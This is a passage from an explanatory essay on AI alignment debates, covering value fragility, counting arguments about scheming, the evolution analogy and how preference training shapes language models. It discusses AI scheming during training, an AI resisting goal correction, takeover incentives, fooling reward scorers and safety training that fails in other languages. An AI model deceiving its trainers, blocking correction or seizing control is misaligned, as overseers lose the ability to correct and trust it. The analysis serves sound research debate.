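The contrast is sharper with more goods. If one of ten goods is left out, the square-root formula gives √(9/10), or about 95%, of the maximum, while a formula that multiplies the ten goods together still gives zero.

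Percentages like these depend on how you assign numbers to the outcomes, so we can check them by measuring the loss in money instead. Under the square-root formula, the AI's plan is exactly as good as a properly divided budget of 6, so the mistake wastes a third of the money, compared with all of it under the product formula.

The kind of error matters too. Suppose the AI's goal includes *z* but gives it too little weight. With the goal *x*^0.45 × *y*^0.45 × *z*^0.10, the AI would divide the budget in proportion to the exponents, spending 10% of it on *z* instead of a third:

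| Share spent on *z* | Plan | Value kept, sum of square roots | Value kept, cube root of product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | (3, 3, 3) | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | (4.05, 4.05, 0.9) | 96% | 82% |
| 1% | (4.455, 4.455, 0.09) | 87% | 40% |
| 0% | (4.5, 4.5, 0) | 82% | 0% |

So even when nothing can replace *z*, an AI that cares about it far too little can preserve most of the value. Yudkowsky's examples belong in the bottom right-hand corner, because they completely leave out something that the rest arguably can't replace. This is convincing for consciousness, since it's hard to see how more art or discoveries would help if nobody experienced them. It is less convincing for boredom, since a person could reasonably think that endless repetition of a wonderful day is worth much less than a varied life but still far more than nothing.

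### Faces without nostrils

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts that an AI would leave out a human value entirely. In the usual examples of fragility, someone writes down human values and forgets to include boredom or consciousness. Grace compares this to describing a human face in words and forgetting to mention nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces learns them imperfectly, but the faces it generates look very much like faces. She expects that an AI that learned about human flourishing from many examples would likewise get much closer to it than one given a written description.

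She thinks even the written description might be better than the ones in the stories, which a writer comes up with in an hour of imagining somebody else's mistakes. A hundred people who spent a hundred years on the description might get quite close.

One weakness of the comparison is that a face generator produces typical faces rather than searching all possible images for the one that scores highest on "looks like a face". When researchers ran that kind of search against image-recognition networks, they found patterns that the networks confidently label as familiar objects but that people don't recognise as anything. One commenter on Grace's essay expected any maximiser to find similar "bugs" in its model of human morality. Reward models have the same problem, since the scores they give can keep rising after the answers have started to get worse.

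The face generator is therefore good evidence about an AI that does what people would typically approve of, but weaker evidence about one that searches for whatever scores highest by its learned idea of approval.

Another commenter objected to the idea that a learned goal could be "close" to human values. Two goals that look similar to a person might be far apart in a network's internal representation, and nobody knows how to define the right measure of distance. The 2ε bound above uses one measure that would be enough, the largest disagreement over any possible outcome, but nobody can check it because it covers outcomes that nobody has thought of.

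### A theorem that covers learned goals

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that goals are fragile whether they are learned from data or written by hand. They begin by comparing two robots to show that the danger comes from competence. An untrained network controls the first, which falls over and lies there. The second is superintelligent and maximises a score that an untrained network assigns to camera images. It would do everything in its power to produce high-scoring images, and the resulting world might look nothing like ours.

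In their theorem, an AI knows its environment and maximises a fixed score for outcomes. They call the result catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold *V*† somewhere between the values the two robots achieve. To avoid catastrophe, the score must carry at least this much information about what the designer wants:

bits ≥ (1/*p*) × D

Here *p* is the highest chance that a capable AI could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. D measures how far the safety threshold is above what an AI with a random goal would achieve. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin flips, one with probability *V*† and the other with probability slightly above the random-goal value. We divide by *p* because most of the good outcomes the designer might describe will turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to describe a great many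 alternatives.

If the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the designer must supply about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. Developers train language models on much more text than that, although only some of it is about what people want. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. They suggest that a single outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes to specify, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

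The theorem rests on a very strong assumption, that you can infer nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. But if you know that burning down a hospital is bad, you can infer a lot about burning down a school. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes are sorted into groups and an AI can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. They argue that this wouldn't help much if all the outcomes in a group are attainable in the same environments. However, Grace expects machine learning to generalise from hospitals to schools, and from both to cases nobody has listed, which the theorem rules out by assumption.

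The result also covers only goals that score outcomes, not goals that judge the AI's actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate people. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, there is some imperfect goal that an AI can optimise gently enough to do better than no optimisation at all.

The amount of optimisation required therefore matters. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* separates two claims. The weaker claim is that every wrong goal becomes dangerous with enough optimisation, and the stronger is that the same amount is enough for every wrong goal. The weaker claim could be true even if a carefully trained AI's goal became dangerous only with more optimisation than any real system could ever apply.

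### Whether people can correct the error

Grace's other doubt is about how much time people would have to correct errors. She agrees that an AI with slightly wrong values would be a big problem if it suddenly took over the world and kept those values forever, though it would not obviously destroy all value. If AIs instead become a growing part of the economy, people can modify them, change their roles and build new ones. The outcome then depends on how fast people correct errors compared with how fast the AIs gain influence.

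She adds that the world already contains many powerful things with somewhat wrong goals, such as corporations and political processes, which laws and social pressure keep roughly in line. She finds this situation fairly alarming, but it isn't obvious to her that AIs would make it worse.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives some support to the idea that people could correct a wrong goal over time. They let the person replace the robot's goal at regular intervals, and they assume that the robot doesn't destroy resources for no reason. They prove that the person keeps gaining until the attributes they care most about are roughly equally important to them, as long as each new goal covers the attributes that currently matter most and the robot changes the world slowly enough between updates. The guarantee fails if the robot interferes with the updates. If the robot might waste resources,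 the only safe course in the model is to switch it off immediately. So correction can prevent the losses in the theorem, but only if the AI allows it, and a capable AI with a slightly wrong goal might have a reason not to.

A published review of Grace's essay argues that the debate had treated two separate claims as one. Yudkowsky's original claim is that if nothing with human values steers events, the future will contain little of worth. The reviewer's simplest argument for this is that even a decent world takes resources, and most other purposes would be better served by using those resources differently. This claim could be true even in a world without AI. The other claim is that if someone writes down a utility function and gives it to a maximiser, a small mistake will ruin everything. Someone could accept the first claim and still think developers will never build a machine like that.

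According to the reviewer, fragility measures how sensitive outcomes are to errors in an AI's values, so it depends on which errors you consider and how they lead to outcomes. Two people could agree on exactly how far off the AI's values are and still disagree about whether value is fragile, because one imagines a maximiser that takes over in a week and the other imagines many roughly decent systems under constant supervision.

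The discussion under the review included a rough mathematical version of this. Near the best possible state of the world, the loss from moving a small distance *d* in some direction is about ½*hd*², where *h* is how sharply value falls off in that direction. If *h* is 0.001, the loss from moving 10 units is only 0.05, but if *h* is 10, the loss from moving a single unit is 5. An error therefore does little damage if it moves the world in directions people hardly care about, or if something prevents the AI from moving it in the directions they do care about.

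### Carlsmith's conditions

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines fragility more exactly. Suppose the values of two agents, A and B, would still differ slightly after each had reflected on them. Value is fragile if a future that A optimises very intensely would, by default, be quite low in value according to B.

The definition concerns the values people would hold after reflection. Two people who disagree now might agree once they had thought everything through, and then fragility would give them no reason to fear each other. Carlsmith's best guess is that slightly different versions of the same person would often end up with the same values.

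He also thinks a slightly wrong goal would probably have to be optimised to an extreme before it lost most of what people value. An AI with slightly odd ideas of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty would behave much like one with the right ideas as long as both stuck to ordinary options. He worries that constant talk of paperclips makes fragility look more plausible than it is, because an AI whose goal is to make paperclips is very different from us, and even mild pursuit of that goal produces very little that people value.

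Some further conditions concern what the AI values:

- **Its appetite for resources.** An AI that wants at least one paperclip would be satisfied almost immediately and could leave the rest of the universe alone. One that wants as many as possible never has enough.
- **Its time horizon.** An AI that cares only about the next week has less reason to reorganise the distant future.
- **Its attitude to other people's values.** If A cares to some extent about how things go by B's standards, A's optimisation may carry B's values along with it. Carlsmith thinks this could make fragility false fairly easily, provided A knows how to be nice to B and doesn't have too many competing priorities.

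Carlsmith is unsure how much it would help to have many powerful agents instead of one. If they divided up the universe and each filled its share with a different kind of office supply, people would be no better off. But agents that live alongside each other may do something other than divide and maximise, and he would like someone to spell out how that would work. There is also a small literature on AIs that don't maximise anything, and if developers can build powerful ones, extreme optimisation may never happen.

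Carlsmith also points out that fragility plays a smaller role in the case for an AI takeover than people assume. It is mainly a reason to expect that people wouldn't like what the AI did afterwards. If taking over were extremely easy, an AI might do it just to get the last 1% of what it wanted, even if a world run by humans already gave it the other 99%. Fragility matters more if a takeover would be difficult and risky. An AI that regarded a human future as worthless would have much more reason to take the risk, so the fragility of the AI's own values could make conflict more likely. Carlsmith suggests that credible promises to share power could reduce that incentive.

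### The same reasoning between people

The argument from extremal Goodhart isn't specific to machines, and in *An even deeper atheism* Carlsmith asks why it wouldn't also apply to people. Some of his friends would be content to repeat a perfect experience endlessly, or to live in a machine that supplied perfect experiences and no contact with reality. By the standards of *Value is Fragile*, these friends would destroy all value if they ever got complete control. Utilitarians who want as much pleasure as possible could split into factions with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure, and each faction would regard the others' ideal universes as nearly worthless.

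Taken to its extreme, the argument implies that you should trust only your present self, since even reading a book or falling in love might change your values a little. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts this. Carlsmith thinks plenty of people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips.

Defenders of the fragility argument could reply that people share genes, brains and upbringings, so their values would converge if they reflected for long enough. That may be right, but it is an empirical claim that Carlsmith says still needs a defence. The reply also weakens the original argument, because if shared features make two people's values safe for each other despite many small differences, an exact match isn't necessary. An AI trained on human examples might then share enough of those features too.

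Carlsmith draws a different lesson, that much of the danger depends on assuming that any single agent has total power. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because laws, checks and balances, and the limits of their own strength prevent anyone from imposing their idea of a perfect world on the rest. He adds that a balance of power isn't enough, because people would need some share of the power to protect what they care about. AIs might become so capable that people had nothing to bargain with.

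A comment under the essay extends the comparison with people to population growth. If adding powerful agents with different values always made you worse off, population growth would be bad for you, since each new person has different values and reduces your share of power. Yet few people would expect to live better in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion. The commenter allows that AIs could be different if they were warlike or formed a coalition against humans. Another difference is that new people are about as strong as you and need your cooperation, while a superintelligence might not need anyone's.

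## Whether counting possible goals predicts what training produces

Even if good goals are rare, MacAskill doubts that their rarity helps much in predicting the goal an AI will end up with. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he points out that most directions in which he could fire a gun would miss the target, but that this is a poor guide to his chances of hitting it if he is aiming.

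If a target is a metre across and 50 metres away, only about 1 in 40,000 possible directions would hit it, so a gun fired in a random direction would almost certainly miss. But someone who aims at the centre and always lands within 20 centimetres of it would hit every time, even though the proportion of directions that miss is the same.

"Against Muddling Through", a 2025 series of essays, replies that if the target is somewhere past the Moon and MacAskill has a musket, you can be confident that he'll miss. It concedes that you can't predict from the complexity of human values which goal an AI is likely to get. It claims only that this complexity rules some goals out and indicates how good the tools would have to be to produce those goals on purpose.

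According to this reply, developers could give an AI human values in roughly two ways. They could write the values down formally, which philosophers have been trying to do for thousands of years. Or they could train the AI to want to work out what people value and then act on it. The second way would require a training target known to produce this motive, which no AI company has, according to the reply. Examples of human behaviour wouldn't work as the target, because behaviour comes from inconsistent drives, and the AI would have to untangle those drives instead of copying what people do.

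MacAskill's comparison assumes that developers can aim about as precisely as the target requires. The musket comparison assumes that the target is out of range, so more careful aiming wouldn't help. Neither comparison is evidence for its own assumption. Both sides accept that the conclusion depends on how precisely training can aim (step 5), and not only on the number of bad goals. Training also differs from shooting in a way that neither comparison captures. A marksman can look at the hole in the target and adjust, but developers see only what a model does in their tests, and several goals might lead to the same behavior.

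### The same count for addition

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against this kind of counting in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), published on the AI Optimists blog. They were responding to an argument about scheming, which means behaving well during training in order to pursue some other goal later. Carlsmith had set it out in a long report. According to the argument, a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since almost any would give it a reason to behave well during training, while a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. So there are "more" possible schemers, and other things being equal, training should produce one.

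Belrose and Pope answer with a parody about overfitting, which is when a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. A network that gets new examples right has to compute something fairly specific, while one that overfits can give any answers outside the training set, so far more networks overfit. By this reasoning, training should produce a network that overfits.

They use the example of a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on 992 of the pairs. About 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 right, and the share of them that also get most of the other pairs right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate. But networks trained this way do learn to solve problems they haven't seen. The count also implies that larger networks should do worse, because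 they can represent more of the functions that fail on unseen problems. In practice, wider networks usually do better.

Real networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by training networks with an extra reward for failing on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training set and no better than guessing on new examples. Many of them had parameters close to those of the good networks, so gradient descent had plenty of opportunities to end up at a bad one. In one experiment with two possible answers, the nearby bad networks all scored below 53%, while ordinary training arrived at a network that scored 98.5%.

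This is strong evidence against inferring "probably" directly from "most", but weaker evidence about AI goals. One critic pointed out that overfitting was a real problem that researchers spent years learning to avoid, and that nobody has yet done the same for scheming. Belrose and Pope also write that deep learning is biased towards networks that generalise the way humans want. Another critic replied that the bias has nothing to do with what humans want. Developers have learned roughly how networks generalise, and when a model does something they don't like, they collect different data and try again, which works if they can see the failure.

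Carlsmith relies more on a "hazy" version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so without some reason to think training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this is "not especially principled." Belrose and Pope reply, correctly, that the same reasoning could be applied to overfitting. But someone who had never seen a trained network would have been sensible to give overfitting substantial weight, so the parody counts less against the hazy version.

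Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. That doesn't follow from the parody, because refuting an argument that something is likely gives no reason to think it almost impossible. They also offer some positive reasons. They argue, for example, that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically on noticing a small sign that it could get away with it. These reasons are plausible, but they are sketched in a few lines, which isn't much support for a figure that low.

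### No neutral way to pick at random

The principle of indifference is to count the possibilities and give each an equal chance. It works for dice because people make them to land on each of their six faces equally often. If you applied it to every angle at which a die could come to rest, you would expect dice to end up balanced on their corners.

Bertrand's paradox, an old probability puzzle, makes the difficulty precise, and *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) applies it to AI. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and someone draws a straight line across the circle at random. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

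- If you pick two random points on the circle and join them, the chance is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3.
- If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle, the chance is 1/2.
- If you pick a random point inside the circle and make it the line's midpoint, the chance is 1/4.

The first figure is a share of the circle's edge. If one corner of the triangle sits on your first point, the second point has to land on the third of the edge between the other two corners. All three methods are random and none is more correct, so the question has no answer until you say how you are drawing the line. Likewise, "How likely is a random goal to be good for people?" has no answer until you say how you are picking the goal.

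One commenter replied that this only moves the problem up a level, because friendly goals would be very rare under almost every way of drawing a goal at random, unless somebody built a lot of specific information into the method. The post's author answered with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any would produce legs, and most would produce a blob of brain. Yet legs are common among clever animals because natural selection favoured them.

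The commenter seems right that a goal chosen at random would almost never be friendly, but training doesn't choose goals at random, and the commenter didn't claim it does. The commenter gave admittedly made-up odds of 1 in 10^9999 that a random superintelligent network would be friendly, then guessed that starting from a model pretrained on human text raised the chance to about 20%, and that post-training raised it to perhaps 50%. On those figures, the chance of a friendly goal depends almost entirely on training, not on how many goals are possible.

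### Seven yes-or-no inputs

A training method's inductive bias is easiest to see in a very small network. A network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output can receive 2^7 = 128 combinations of inputs. A function assigns an answer to each combination, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38.

Suppose the correct rule is "answer yes if the first input is yes", and the network trains on 64 of the 128 possible combinations of inputs. Then 2^64 functions (about 1.8 × 10^19) fit the training data perfectly. If all of them were equally likely, the network would get about half of the remaining combinations right, no better than chance.

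To predict what a real network would do, we need to give each function a weight, *w*(*f*), equal to the share of random parameter settings that produce it. If training works like picking at random among the settings that fit the data, then

P(*f* | data) = *w*(*f*) / Σ *w*(*g*)

where the sum covers every function *g* that fits the data. An even draw is the special case in which all the weights are equal.

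Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated the weights for this seven-input case. They set a network's parameters at random, without any training, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this up to ten billion times. With equal weights, the chance of seeing even one function twice in ten billion tries would be less than 1 in 10^18. In fact some functions came up again and again, and they were mostly simple ones, whose list of 128 answers compresses well. The weights had an upper limit that shrank exponentially as complexity rose, roughly

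*w*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*a*K(*f*) + *b*)

where K is an estimate of the function's complexity, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the network.

These networks were untrained, so gradient descent might have had a quite different bias. Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*. On several image and text tasks, they compared how often training arrived at a particular function with how often random parameters that fit the training data would produce it. The two matched closely. Most of the bias therefore seems to come from how parameters translate into functions, and less from the details of gradient descent.

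Even if each simple function is more likely than each complex one, complex functions could still be more likely overall, because each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that neural networks' bias toward simple functions is strong enough to counteract this growth. Starting the networks with much larger random parameters weakened the bias. Those networks still fitted the training data, but they did worse on new inputs when the correct rule was simple. All the networks did badly when the correct rule was complex.

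So the bias helps when what developers want is simple for the network. The seven-input experiments don't show whether human values are simple in this sense.

### Counting with weights

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, objected that Belrose and Pope had refuted an argument that relied on the wrong count. He said they had counted functions when they should have counted the ways of producing each function.

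He explains this with computer programs, and the seven-input case will do as an example. Suppose a program is chosen by tossing a coin 200 times and writing down the results. If the correct rule takes 10 bits to write, the other 190 can be anything, so 2^190 of the possible programs compute it. A program that memorises has to list all 128 answers, which leaves 72 bits free. There are 2^64 such lists that fit the training data, which makes 2^64 × 2^72 = 2^136 programs. Programs that compute the simple rule therefore outnumber those that memorise by a factor of 2^54, or about 18 quadrillion. Counting done this way predicts that networks will generalise, so the parody no longer works against it.

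Hubinger thinks the same kind of count may still favour unintended goals. A commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay explains the intuition by pointing out that "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness". A program that stops after "is" would take its goal from whatever bits happened to come next. Almost any such goal would fit the training data if the AI was clever enough to realise it should give the right answers for now.

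Suppose it takes *h* bits to specify the goal that developers want, and *d* bits to make an AI with some arbitrary goal act during training as if it had the intended one. The odds in favour of an unintended goal are about 2^(*h*−*d*) to 1. If *h* is 60 and *d* is 50, an unintended goal is about a thousand times as likely as the intended one. If *h* is 40 and *d* is still 50, the intended goal is about a thousand times as likely. I invented these figures to illustrate the calculation, but nobody has better estimates.

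The argument also depends on the AI being capable of calculated pretence. The same commenter says this was far beyond the CoinRun agent, which ran to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin, and doubts that it describes even the best language models well. If such pretence is ruled out for other reasons, the commenter thinks counting provides negligible evidence of doom.

CoinRun is a fairly encouraging case. Another commenter notes that placing the coin randomly in just a couple of percent of training levels fixed the problem. A huge number of strange rules would have fitted those extra levels too, but the agent learned to go for the coin. The commenter also asks what counting adds once you have weights. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet you can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

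Defenders answer that the label doesn't matter because every reasonable set of weights they have tried puts most of the total on goals that differ from what people want. But as the second commenter replied, nobody can neatly derive image recognition or helpful assistants from a theory of networks either, and developers have built both. The same objection would have wrongly ruled them out.

Belrose rejected the comparison with programs altogether. She argued that training adjusts the parameters of a network whose size and running time are fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Hubinger agreed that program length is in some respects a badly wrong model of networks, but he was using it to show how to count consistently. He also said he had no airtight proof that deception was likely. He has since put more of his effort into experiments.

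### Why nobody can compute the weights for goals

For networks with seven inputs, researchers could find how much weight each function gets by setting the parameters at random and recording the network's 128 answers. There is no equivalent list of answers for identifying a network's goals, and a network with random parameters has no goals. Ten billion random draws could fail to produce a network that can hold a conversation, let alone one that can scheme.

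Weighting by simplicity requires a definition of simplicity. Carlsmith calls discussions of it "problematically vague" about both what the word means and how training is supposed to select for it. Hubinger defines it as the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm. Both this length and the length of a description of human values depend on the programming language. A pretrained model's existing concepts might make *h* small, but they might make "what gets a high score" just as short to specify.

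Post-training starts from a pretrained model, so it is also wrong to weight goals by how likely random parameters are to produce them. The right weight for each goal would be how likely further training is to move that particular model towards it, which depends on the data, the order of the data and the reward.

Belrose and Pope raise a more basic doubt about counting goals. They regard a goal as a convenient description of a pattern of behaviour, not a separate part inside the AI that training has to fill in. Their example is a hospital system that asks a language model for many surgical plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest risk. You might say its goal is to avoid lawsuits. But if you gave it vastly more plans to choose from, it would find plans that fool the scorer, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never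 operate, rather than discover blackmail as a way to avoid lawsuits.

The example is good evidence that a component labelled "objective" needn't make the whole system pursue that objective cunningly. The patient still doesn't get the operation, though. And some people do pursue one aim for decades by very flexible means. An AI that behaved that way would be just as dangerous if its "goal" were only a description of its behaviour.

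### The comparison with evolution

Since nobody can calculate the weights, Yudkowsky and Soares turn to the example of evolution and contraception, the one case in which an optimiser has already produced general intelligence. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* objects that their book offers something closer to an extended metaphor than an argument, with no clear premises and no theory that data could refute.

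Pope had given more specific objections in 2023, in response to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. He separates three levels at which people and AIs learn:

| | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between brain cells | Parameters |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of brain cells | Activity in the network |

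Evolution works on the top row. It can change how people learn and what they find rewarding, but each generation has to learn its skills and values again. Gradient descent works directly on the middle row. Pope compares evolution's task to landing a plane at a particular airport when you can control only the shape of the fuselage at takeoff and don't know where the airport is.

He adds that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them value it. A language model learns a great deal about human values during training, so it has a concept of them that training can act on.

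Pope also thinks the difference between ancestral and modern people is more like the difference between two models trained on different data, because modern people have much the same genes but grew up among different things. You would expect two such models to differ more than one model does between training and use. In his view, people misread the change from the ancestral environment to the modern one when they treat it as a case of one system that behaved well in training and then went wrong when it met something new.

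He says people develop a taste for ice cream because their brains reward them for eating it, which makes them want more. To stop an AI from acquiring an unwanted taste this way, he says, "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions." He acknowledges that this isn't easy, because developers often use learned reward models whose exact behaviour they don't know.

These objections weaken the comparison considerably, but some are stronger than others. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters directly, but nobody knows which parameters hold a model's values, and the adjustments are made to reduce error on the training examples, which several sets of values might achieve. A model that has the concept of human values can come to care about them, but it will also have the concept of pleasing a rater, and Pope's point doesn't establish which concept training will reinforce.

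The point about upbringing is correct, but it doesn't fully explain contraception. Many women who took the pill in the 1960s had grown up without it, yet they could see that it would give them something they wanted. Pope could fairly answer that evolution never trained those women directly, the way developers train a model, so their behaviour still isn't a test of what gradient descent would do.

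As with ice cream, the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal even though the researchers never rewarded a bad action. Developers also need to include situations in training where the right and wrong goals lead to different actions. That was easy in CoinRun because, once the researchers saw the failure, they knew exactly which two goals the agent had confused.

Belrose and Pope later argued that evolution's problem was easier than it looks. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where nearly all the dots are flies, either aim would feed the frog equally well, and Belrose and Pope don't think there is a precise fact about which aim it has. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behaved the right way in the situations they were likely to meet, and training only has to do the same for AIs.

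One reader objected to this claim, pointing out that South Korea's fertility rate had fallen to 0.78 children per woman. By the standard of reproductive success, people behaved the right way until their situation changed, and then many of them stopped. How much this should worry developers depends on whether they can anticipate and train for the situations a powerful AI would meet, including any in which it could take control. Developers can't safely give an AI a real opportunity to take control, and a capable AI might recognize a simulated one.

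*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that the case doesn't rest on evolution. Evolution illustrates a more general claim, that training for success produces a mind with many internal drives that happen to balance out in the conditions of training. The reply cites current models as a sign of this, since their safety training may hold in English and then fail when a user switches to Portuguese. But the same models follow ordinary instructions in languages that their instruction training barely covered. Developers wanted both helpfulness and restraint to carry over to other languages, and only helpfulness did so reliably.

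## How language models acquire human preferences

The critics' reply works only if a language model learns what people value before anyone tries to give it a goal. Post-training would then only have to make the model act on part of what it has learned. Whether this is plausible depends on what each stage of training does to the model.

### What a model learns by predicting text

Suppose a story in the pretraining data reads "Tom read his sister's diary aloud at dinner. When he looked up, she was", and the next word is "crying". The model's error on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave. The error is about 4.6 if the model gave "crying" a 1% chance, and about 1.6 if it gave 20%. To get from 1% to 20%, the model has to represent more than grammar. It also has to represent, in some form, that people keep diaries private and that having one read aloud is humiliating.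 Gradient descent favours parameters that hold this information, because they also reduce the error on thousands of other passages about secrets and embarrassment.

Many texts contain explicit praise or blame, such as reviews, court judgments, job references and letters to advice columns. Others record requests and how people responded to them. When a guest in a novel says "it's freezing in here", somebody usually closes a window. A model that predicts such responses well has learned to infer what people want when they only hint at it. The user of the Outcome Pump had to specify that the mother should be alive when she left the building, but a model trained on a few thousand accounts of rescues has plenty of evidence that people who ask for a rescue mean this.

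The same process teaches a model about cruelty. If the narrator is a torturer, the most likely next sentence may be a cruel one, and a model that always predicted kindness would make large errors on crime novels and internet arguments. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, call the result a "mixture of personas", any of which the right prompt can bring out. They say a model absorbs most of its patterns of reasoning during pretraining, together with whatever values are in the text. Pretraining does not reward the nurse's way of answering over the torturer's, because each is the correct prediction in its own story.

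### Favouring some continuations

Post-training changes which of these continuations the model tends to produce. When developers use ratings, they first train the reward model on pairs of answers. The usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores that the reward model gives the two answers. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

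Some developers use written principles and have a language model choose the answer that follows them better. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu et al., 2023) tested this with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". For the largest models, this was enough to produce a harmless assistant, although longer lists of principles gave finer control over particular harms. The principle contains almost no information about what is best for humanity, so the model judging the answers had to supply it, just as Davis's 12-word rule about admirable dead people relied on an AI that already understood them.

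Developers then train the language model itself to earn high scores. If they rewarded nothing else, the model might drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. So the standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model:

J(π) = E[*r*(*y*)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π(*y*) and π₀(*y*) are the probabilities that the new model and the pretrained model give answer *y*, and E[*r*(*y*)] is the new model's average reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)), which is zero if π and π₀ are identical and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how heavily the formula penalizes that difference. In practice, developers usually measure the divergence from a version of the pretrained model that has already trained on some sample answers, instead of from π₀.

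The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / Z

You take the pretrained probability of each answer, multiply it by e^(*r*(*y*)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best, write the objective as one sum and rearrange it:

J(π) = Σ π(*y*) × [*r*(*y*) − β ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*))] = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

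The term β ln Z is the same for every π. The divergence can't be negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so J is highest there.

Suppose the lonely woman from the earlier example writes to a pretrained model that suggests something like a choir 1% of the time and sends jokes otherwise. Raters prefer the choir suggestion, and its reward is 5β higher than that of the jokes. Training therefore multiplies the odds of the choir suggestion by e⁵, or about 148, which raises them from 1 to 99 to about 148 to 99. The trained model suggests something like a choir about 60% of the time.

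The result depends heavily on how common the behaviour was to begin with:

| Pretrained probability | After an advantage of 2β | After 5β | After 10β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99.3% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 6.9% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0007% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

This calculation is the best mathematical case for the critics' reply. The change from 1% to 60% has a KL divergence of about 2.1 nats, or 3 bits. Specifying a thoughtful letter to a lonely woman takes thousands of bits, but pretraining has already supplied them, so the ratings only have to select the letter. If human values work the same way, *k*, the number of bits needed to specify them, could be very large even though developers have to supply only a small part.

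Those 3 bits cover only one kind of request, though. Raters see a tiny fraction of the situations a model will meet, so the model has to extend their preferences to the rest, and the formula doesn't describe how. The reward in the formula may also be wrong. If raters prefer flattery by 5β, flattery goes from 1% to 60% in the same way.

The formula also implies that post-training makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it. If a cruel answer has a 1% probability before post-training and its reward is 5β lower than the alternative's, its probability falls to about 1 in 14,700. A billion conversations would still produce about 68,000 cruel answers. A user would see them more often by writing a prompt that makes them much more likely in the pretrained model.

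Real training only approximates π\*, and some developers no longer apply the penalty. *DAPO* (2025) describes a recipe for teaching models to solve maths problems by reinforcement learning. It drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. It is harder to predict how a model will end up from its pretraining when the penalty restrains it less.

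### Comparing models with people

If this account of training is right, chatbots should agree with people about right and wrong fairly often. Some researchers have tested this by asking people to rate chatbots' moral advice, and the ratings have been very high.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), 501 American adults judged moral explanations from a GPT model and from other people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, participants rated the model's explanations as more morally correct and trustworthy, and agreed with them more often, but the differences were small. In a second study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more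 moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, while the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

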